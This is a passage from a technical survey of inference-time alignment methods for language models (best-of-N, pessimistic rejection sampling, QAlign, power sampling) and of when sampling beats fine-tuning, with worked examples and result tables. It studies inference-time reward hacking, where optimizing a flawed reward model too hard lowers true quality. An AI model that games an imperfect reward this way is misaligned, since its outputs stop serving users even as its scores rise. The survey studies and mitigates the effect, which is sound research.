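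Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if the ratio π*(x)/a(x) has a known bound C_∞. The first term then becomes R_max·exp(−N/C_∞), so about C_∞·log(R_max/ε) candidates reduce it to ε before the second term gets large. Without such a bound, best-of-N may need twice as many candidates to halve the share of π* that it can't return often enough, which also raises the limit on the reward error.

When the reward only records whether an answer is correct, the policy that returns only correct answers is a hard filter, so its average ratio equals its largest and the two kinds of coverage are the same.

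### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a target that protects against reward errors. For any policy π with coverage C_π, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound and the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means give

E_π[r*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − √(C_π·ε²) ≥ E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·C_π − ε²/(2β)

for every β > 0. The right-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of the true reward. Since C_π is one plus the chi-squared divergence, maximizing this estimate means maximizing the estimated reward minus a chi-squared penalty. The solution is

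p(x) = a(x)·max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β)

where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the target with linear weights from the section on exact rejection sampling. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw N responses from the base model and compute their estimated rewards.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over these responses is 1.
3. Apply rejection sampling, accepting a response with probability (r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ), or never if its reward is below λ.

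The second step needs only a sorted list of the rewards. It first assumes that every response has a positive weight, which gives λ as the mean reward minus β. If this λ exceeds the lowest reward, the step drops the responses with that reward and solves for λ again with the rest, repeating until λ is below every remaining reward.

For the pool of 70 responses of kind A, 20 of B, 9 of C and 1 of D, with β = 0.25, the mean reward is 0.323, so the first λ is 0.073. This is above kind A's reward of 0, so A drops out. Recomputing λ over the remaining 30 percent of responses gives (0.323 − 0.25)/0.3 = 0.24, which is below kind B's reward of 0.69, so B, C and D stay. Their weights are 1.8, 5.5 and 14.7, and each output takes about 15 candidates. Kind D makes up 15 percent of the target, and the mean true reward is 1.04, more than twice the best value for the exponential tilt.

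The result still depends on β. The true reward peaks at about 1.16 near β = 0.11, slightly below the 1.20 of best-of-20. With β = 0.01, the method returns only kind D. The guarantee against degradation holds as N grows at a fixed β, so it doesn't protect against setting β too low.

With enough candidates, the regret is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the result matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Huang and colleagues point out that in some cases no τ lets a KL penalty match the bound, because it does less to discourage large increases in the probability of rare responses. Their method needs on the order of √C·R_max/ε candidates, up to logarithmic factors, which is somewhat more than best-of-N needs for its weaker guarantee. In practice C and ε are unknown, so users have to tune β.

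### Experiments with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), college mathematics and chemistry questions (from MMLU), and 512 harder mathematics problems (from MATH). They generated about 20,000 responses per question with each of several small open-weight models and used four reward models to choose among them. The next table gives the relative change in accuracy from the base model, Mistral-7B. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates, and InferenceTimePessimism could use up to the same number.

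| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B parameters | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-based, 2B | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-based, 3B | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N was worse than taking a single response, and pessimism prevented the loss. With the strongest one, best-of-N was clearly better on GSM8K, even with thousands of candidates. Huang and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for one GSM8K question and found that the highest-rated incorrect response scored below the highest-rated correct one. For that question, best-of-N always selects a correct answer once the batch is large enough, so pessimism can only hurt.

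The comparison also favors pessimism, because the table uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N does about as well as their method. They attribute this to the rewards being either right or wrong, a setting where their theory predicts little difference. A small test on open-ended instructions was too noisy to tell the methods apart, so the case where pessimism should help most remains largely untested.

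### Finding the turning point

If tuned best-of-N is good enough, the problem is to find the right N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines inference-time reward hacking as what happens when, beyond some threshold, the true reward falls while the estimated reward and the divergence from the base model keep rising. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

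Their main theorem says that as N grows, the true reward of best-of-N either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, although steady improvement is one of the possibilities. The theorem is also too broad as stated, since it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose the good responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the estimated reward, plus the top 0.1 percent. Best-of-N then returns a good response 40 percent of the time with 1 candidate, 60 percent with 4, 5 percent with 50 and 99 percent with 5,000, so the true reward has two turning points. The claim holds in the more familiar case where quality rises with the estimated reward and then falls.

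Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point using a set of responses for which both rewards are known. This requires a trusted judge, such as human raters or a reward model too expensive for regular use. If there are several turning points, the method may return the wrong one.

They tested it on responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward and training small reward models to imitate them. Where hacking occurred, tuning N, or tuning τ in importance resampling, recovered the peak true reward. When a small model's scores conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best choice was to ignore them and use the base model. In a separate simulation, they made the estimated reward misleading only for the top 5 percent of responses. With about 50 candidates, importance resampling with a tuned τ achieved a true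 reward about 10 percent higher than best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws N at random (one plus a Poisson-distributed number) and returns the highest-rated of N candidates. When a response's reward is its quantile among base-model responses, the output distribution is within 0.007 nats of a reward tilt with the same mean reward. Best-of-Poisson approximates that tilt with little compute, but like best-of-N, it degrades when the average N is too high.

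Softer selection helped less in a test on robot control. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chose among 75 candidates per decision. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. The better settings of importance resampling raised this by eight or nine percentage points, and very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of reward error.

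### Penalizing unusual responses

The chi-squared penalty treats all departures from the base model alike, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that this is too conservative, and subtract a separate penalty from each response's reward. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. The penalty is the network's squared prediction error, because a response with a large error is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably.

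They trained the network on GSM8K questions only and selected among up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

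The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. The reward model did more harm than good there, so these results are little help in deciding how to combine a penalty with a useful reward. Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In the example Yu and colleagues discuss, the response with the highest reward was long and wrong, and it lacked the required answer format.

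### Is average squared error the right measure?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to the use of squared error to measure reward quality in these guarantees. Doubling every estimated reward changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-N selects. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between two responses, which show which one is better but not by how much. Huang and colleagues, who include Block, acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure.

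Sriraman and Block instead measure how often r̂ and r* disagree about which of two base-model responses is better, counting a tie under only one of the two rewards as half a disagreement. They also replace mean true reward with the win rate, the probability that the output beats a base-model response. Under these measures, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor with the right N, though it still degrades when N is too large. The chi-squared method can have many times the regret of a better alternative.

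Their alternative fixes M, draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M. As N grows, the output approaches the base model's distribution over the top 1/M of responses, so no response becomes much more than M times as frequent as under the base model. In the four-kind example, M = 10 gives 90 percent kind C and 10 percent kind D, with a mean true reward of 1.45. This is higher than for every other method above, partly because the top tenth happens to contain exactly these two kinds. With M = 100, the method returns only kind D, so M needs tuning just as β does.

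The objection about scale is strong for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of responses. It is weaker for the reward tilt, where doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving τ. A clearer flaw in mean squared error is that it penalizes constant errors. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by 1, its mean squared error is 1, but the distribution each of these samplers returns is unchanged.

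Pairwise error has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how bad a mistake is. The two rewards would disagree on 2 percent of pairs whether kind D were slightly worse than kind A or catastrophic. Win rate is a reasonable goal for style or helpfulness, but for rare harmful responses the size of the loss matters. For right-or-wrong answers, the choice between win rate and mean reward makes little difference because both rank policies the same way.

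Both measures average over base-model responses, so the most damaging errors are hard to find. A random sample of 100 labeled responses often contains none of kind D, and both errors then appear to be zero. Labeling the responses that the sampler returns is more informative. With best-of-100, 63 percent of these are of kind D, so the chance that five labeled responses include none is less than 1 percent.

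## Deciding between sampling and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a reward has the same tilted target distribution as sampling, so a flawed reward distorts the outputs of both. Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute once, after which each output takes a single generation. But the trained model ends up some distance from the target, and drawing more outputs doesn't reduce that distance. Sampling requires no compute in advance but takes several candidates for every output, and it gets closer to the target as the compute budget grows.

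### The break-even point

Let F be the cost of training, measured in generations of a typical text, and A the sampler's acceptance rate. Producing n outputs costs F + n generations with a fine-tuned model and n/A with a sampler. The totals are equal when

n = F/(1/A − 1)

If training takes as much compute as 10 million generations, fine-tuning uses less total compute than sampling after about 101,000 outputs at an acceptance rate of 1 percent, and after 1.1 million outputs at 10 percent.

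*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) reports a training run that used about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO, a preference-tuning method, on 271,000 preference pairs. Generating text with a model of that size takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10¹² for a 500-token response, so the run used as much compute as generating about 2.2 million responses. Fine-tuning would therefore use less total compute than sampling after about 22,000 accepted outputs if 1 percent of samples are accepted, or 243,000 if 10 percent are.

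The sampler also has to score every candidate. A string search or a unit test takes almost no compute, but a reward model as large as the base model needs about as many operations to score a response as the base model needed to generate it, which doubles the compute per candidate. With F at 10 million, the break-even points fall to 50,000 and 526,000 outputs.

When the acceptance rate A varies across prompts, the average number of candidates per output is the average of 1/A, which the hardest prompts dominate. If half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 50 percent and the other half 1 percent, an output takes 51 candidates on average. Averaging the acceptance rates instead would give about four candidates, and would put the break-even point at 3.4 million outputs rather than the correct 200,000.

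### Waiting time

A sampler can generate independent candidates in parallel, so the user waits only as long as the slowest one takes. At an acceptance rate of 10 percent, a batch of 44 candidates includes at least one accepted candidate 99 percent of the time. At an acceptance rate of 1 percent, reaching the same probability takes 459 candidates. The independent Metropolis–Hastings chain can also generate its candidates in parallel, because it can choose among them after all of them are finished.

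A chain that regenerates part of its current text must run its steps in sequence, because each proposal depends on the outcome of the previous step. If a step rewrites half the text on average, 1,024 steps take as long as generating 512 complete responses in sequence. At ten seconds per response, that is 85 minutes. This is too slow for conversation, but it matters little for an overnight job because chains for different prompts can run in parallel. The two best-known comparisons of sampling with fine-tuning use chains of this kind.

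### QAlign against a preference-tuned model

Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, samples from the reward tilt by repeating three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Keep everything before that position and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new response with probability min(1, exp((r(new) − r(old))/τ) × length(old)/length(new)).

The base model's probabilities cancel because the base model generated both endings. The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, since the chain is more likely to pick any given position in a shorter response. QAlign therefore needs no log-probabilities and could run on a closed model whose interface can continue a partial response, though Faria and Smith tested it only on open-weight models.

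QAlign takes a majority vote over the answers of all the texts its chain visits. For open-ended tasks, it returns the visited text that shares the most words with the others.

The main test used the 8-billion-parameter models from Tülu 3, a fully open model family. Faria and Smith applied QAlign and three alternatives to the version without preference training, and compared them with majority voting on the DPO version. The reward model was trained on the same preference data as the DPO model. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent, using 1,024 responses per question. Weighted voting counts each answer in proportion to its importance weight.

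| Test | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO model, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

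QAlign and the DPO model used roughly equal compute per question. QAlign generates half as many tokens, but the reward model must also process them. QAlign's average is 1.5 points higher, mostly because of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Without TruthfulQA, QAlign averages 70.9 and the DPO model 70.7, and the DPO model is slightly ahead on three of the other four tests. The abstract's claim that QAlign outperforms DPO across these datasets is therefore too strong.

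QAlign overtook the DPO model only after many samples. This result supports using QAlign when someone has a reward model, can't fine-tune, and can generate hundreds of responses per question. It is weaker evidence for replacing an existing preference-tuned model.

QAlign's advantage over other uses of the same base model is clearer. Best-of-N did badly because choosing the best of 1,024 candidates optimizes an imperfect reward too strongly. Under Faria and Smith's formula for normally distributed rewards, best-of-1,024 reaches about the same typical reward as a tilt with τ equal to a third of the rewards' standard deviation. In a second experiment, with a reward model trained for school mathematics and up to 4,096 solutions per problem, best-of-N led for a while on GSM8K but then declined, while QAlign kept improving. On a variant of GSM8K with altered numbers and irrelevant clauses, QAlign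 only matched plain majority voting, which needs no reward model.

### Power sampling against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use no reward model at all. Their target is a power of the base model's own probability,

P(x) = a(x)^α, with α > 1

which makes likely texts more likely. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that this is a reward tilt with r(x) = log a(x) and τ = 1/(α − 1). Karan and Du use α = 4, so τ is 1/3.

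The power target raises the probability of each whole text to the power α. Sampling at temperature 1/α instead raises each token's probability to that power, which produces a different distribution over texts. Suppose a model starts with "a" 44 percent of the time and then has only one possible continuation. Otherwise it starts with "b" and has two equally likely continuations, so each of those texts has probability 0.28. With α = 4, the power target starts with "a" 75 percent of the time because the most likely text starts that way, while low-temperature sampling starts with "a" only 28 percent of the time.

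Karan and Du's sampler extends the text by 192 tokens at low temperature, then makes ten attempts to improve it. Each attempt picks a random position, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The sampler then adds the next 192 tokens. They compared it with reinforcement learning by GRPO, applied to the same models with mathematics problems as training data. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems and GPQA Diamond of 198 graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy in percent:

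| Model | Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
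| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

With both Qwen models, reinforcement learning scores three to four points higher than power sampling on mathematics, the subject it was trained on, but power sampling solves six more programming problems with one model and ten more with the other. The large gap for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval mostly reflects a bad training run, since the GRPO version solves fewer problems than its base model. Sampling at a low temperature, which requires no extra compute, accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

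Power sampling kept more variety than GRPO. Given many attempts per problem, it solved as many problems as the base model did, while the GRPO model leveled off earlier. For a user who can check answers and try again, that may matter more than a few points of accuracy on the first attempt.

Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a 679-token response. Their formula is an approximation for texts with many blocks, and this response has only four. Counting block by block gives a multiplier of about 14. The multiplier grows with length and reaches about 40 at their limit of 3,072 tokens.

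They compare this compute with one pass of GRPO over a dataset as large as the test set, but training compute is spent only once. A pass over the 7,500 training problems with 16 responses each takes 120,000 generations. The parameter updates add the equivalent of roughly three generations per response, which brings the total to about 480,000. Sampling takes 13 extra generations per answer, so about 36,000 answers use as much extra compute as one training pass.

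### Where to cut the text

A random cut usually falls too late to change the approach to a problem. If a solution commits to a method at token 10 of 1,000, only 1 percent of cuts reopen that choice. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's *Reasoning with Sampling* (May 2026), a follow-up to the paper with the same main title, cuts mostly where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped. The acceptance rule accounts for the uneven choice of positions, so the target is still the power distribution. In a simplified model where all lines of reasoning are about equally likely, the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens.

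On MATH-500, the new rule raised accuracy with Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 73.1 to 79.0 percent. The improvement over random cuts was statistically significant in two of six tests, so its size depends heavily on the model and the task. A language model that labeled the cuts without being told their source placed 19.6 percent of the rule's cuts at real decision points, compared with 5.6 percent of random cuts. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) follows the same idea and also skips blocks in which the model's prediction of every token is nearly certain.

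Zhou and colleagues claim an improvement over models trained with reinforcement learning, but their main comparison doesn't include any such model. They do compare their chain with best-of-N at matched compute. For each question, they let best-of-N generate at least as many tokens as the chain had used, then picked the response with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Model | Test | One low-temperature sample | Best-of-N, ordinary samples | Best-of-N, low temperature | Chain with targeted cuts |
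|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| | HumanEval | 56.5 | 49.1 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| | AIME 2026 | 6.2 | 10.4 | 4.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| | HumanEval | 72.3 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| | AIME 2026 | 6.2 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 9.9 |

The chain beats the better version of best-of-N by about two or three points on MATH-500 and loses to it once on HumanEval. Comparing the methods at equal token counts ignores waiting time, which is shorter for best-of-N because its candidates can run in parallel.

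### Doubts about the power target

Two papers from the second half of 2026 question whether these gains come from the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) finds that the samplers don't converge at realistic budgets. As α grew, Karan and Du's chain accepted almost only more probable texts, much like a simple hill climb. In a sequential Monte Carlo version with 64 partial texts, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simple search that periodically kept and copied the most probable partial texts achieved largely the same gains as the sequential Monte Carlo version.

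Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models directly towards the power target. They started from low-temperature sampling, so training only had to add the information about later tokens that low-temperature sampling ignores. By their measurements, the fine-tuned models' output was much closer to the target than the samplers' output, but fine-tuning improved on low-temperature decoding only for some models and tasks. Their training loss equals KL(s‖p) minus the unknown log Z, so it can rank two models by closeness to the target but can't measure how far either is from it. The experiment is still good evidence that getting closer to the power distribution doesn't reliably improve answers.

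Zhou and colleagues' results only partly fit this reading. Their chain did somewhat better than picking the most probable complete text, and picking the most probable of several low-temperature samples was sometimes worse than taking a single sample. Probability is a useful guide up to a point, but the search procedure also matters.

The other paper, *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026), reports that power sampling can make correct solutions more probable and still worsen the final answer after a vote. For example, suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40, with 0.21 from one solution and the rest from many rare ones. One wrong answer has probability 0.22, all from a single solution, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over other wrong answers. Without power sampling, a majority vote over many samples picks the correct answer. Power sampling with α = 4 nearly eliminates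 the rare solutions, which raises the correct answer's probability to 0.45 but the wrong answer's to 0.55, so the wrong answer wins the vote.

### Training on accepted samples

A sampler's outputs can also serve as training data. For a target p and a trained model s,

KL(p‖s) = E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log s(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The second is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, and exact samples from p give an unbiased estimate of it. Training on texts that pass a filter therefore minimizes KL(p‖s) for the filtered target, as Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) note in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*.

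Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the other direction, KL(s‖p), which can be low even for a model that repeats a few correct solutions and drops the others. Kruszewski and colleagues developed a training method that can be set anywhere between the two directions, and tested it on theorem proving in Lean, a system that checks formal proofs automatically. The trained model proved the most theorems within 256 attempts when the setting was near KL(p‖s), and had the highest single-attempt success rate when it was near KL(s‖p). Existing methods also fell along this trade-off, so the choice depends on whether the user will draw one answer or many.

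The cost is easy to work out. Collecting M accepted texts takes M/A generations, and one pass of training on them costs about 3M more. The trained model then saves 1/A − 1 generations per output, so the break-even point is

n = M(1/A + 3)/(1/A − 1)

The break-even number of outputs is 1.04M at an acceptance rate of 1 percent and 1.44M at 10 percent. Training therefore saves compute overall after about as many outputs as the training set contains. If the accepted texts are also useful as outputs, the only extra compute is the 3M for training. A project can start by sampling, keep the accepted texts, and fine-tune on them later if it still needs more outputs.

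Sampling 100 candidates per prompt yields about 50 accepted texts for a prompt with a 50 percent pass rate, but only about one for a prompt with a 1 percent pass rate. Training on the pooled texts would therefore concentrate on prompts the model already handles well. Taking the same number of accepted texts from each prompt avoids this, but requires far more candidates for the hard prompts.

Tomihari and Sato apply the same approach to the power target by running a power sampler offline and training the model on its outputs. They report that the trained model matches or exceeds power sampling on reasoning tasks while using much less compute per answer. Given Talwar and colleagues' findings, the trained model probably learns more from the sampler's bias toward likely solutions than from the exact power distribution.

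### Correcting a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model can also supply the candidates, with a sampler correcting the error that training left behind. If training raises the acceptance rate from A to A′, it pays for itself after

n = F/(1/A − 1/A′)

outputs. For texts that contain "amazing", Kim and colleagues' trained model saves 432 candidates per output. Even if each of its 800,000 training samples cost as much as five generations, the training would pay for itself after about 9,000 outputs, although some error remains in their distribution.

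Reducing the error further can eliminate the saving from training a proposal. At a total variation distance of 0.01 in Eikema's experiments, the trained proposal for "amazing" needed more candidates than exact filtering of the base model, so training would not save compute for any number of outputs. For the much rarer "Wikileaks", the trained proposal saved about 5,400 candidates per output. If training took as much compute as 10 million generations, it would take about 1,850 outputs to save that much.

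Combining several fine-tuned models helps when the objective keeps changing. Kurennoy and colleagues motivate their method by the compute needed to retrain for every trade-off between rewards. Suppose a developer wants ten different balances of accuracy and brevity, and each training run takes as much compute as 10 million generations. Training ten separate models takes the equivalent of 100 million generations. Training two specialists, one for accuracy and one for brevity, takes only 20 million, but choosing each output from three candidates then takes six generations instead of one, because both models evaluate every token. The combination uses less compute overall up to a total of 16 million outputs. It can miss the ideal trade-off if the specialists are imperfectly trained.

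### A decision table

The break-even points in the table are calculated for a training run that uses as much compute as 10 million generations. They change in proportion to the compute used for training.

| Consideration | Sampling suits | Fine-tuning suits | Evidence or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs | Fewer than F/(1/A − 1) | More than that | 101,000 outputs at 1% acceptance, 1.1 million at 10% |
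| Changing objectives | Rewards or constraints that change before training pays for itself | One stable objective | Every change costs another F. Two specialists can replace ten models up to 16 million outputs |
| Closed weights | Filters and reward tilts with the base model as proposal | Only models whose provider offers fine-tuning | The weight is b(x), so no probabilities are needed. QAlign also has to continue partial texts |
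| Required exactness | Outputs that must match the target's proportions, with a known cap or a measured error | Uses that tolerate an error of unknown size | Filtering the base model is exact. The trained model for "amazing" stayed 0.63 nats away even after filtering |
| KL from the base model | Up to about 5 nats | Larger shifts, with a correction if accuracy matters | At least 148 candidates per output at 5 nats and 22,000 at 10. Training pays off by 68,000 and 450 outputs |
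| Text length | Long texts whose weights stay within fixed limits | Changes of style that affect every token | A shift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A reward between 0 and 1 at τ = 0.5 never needs more than 7.4 candidates on average |
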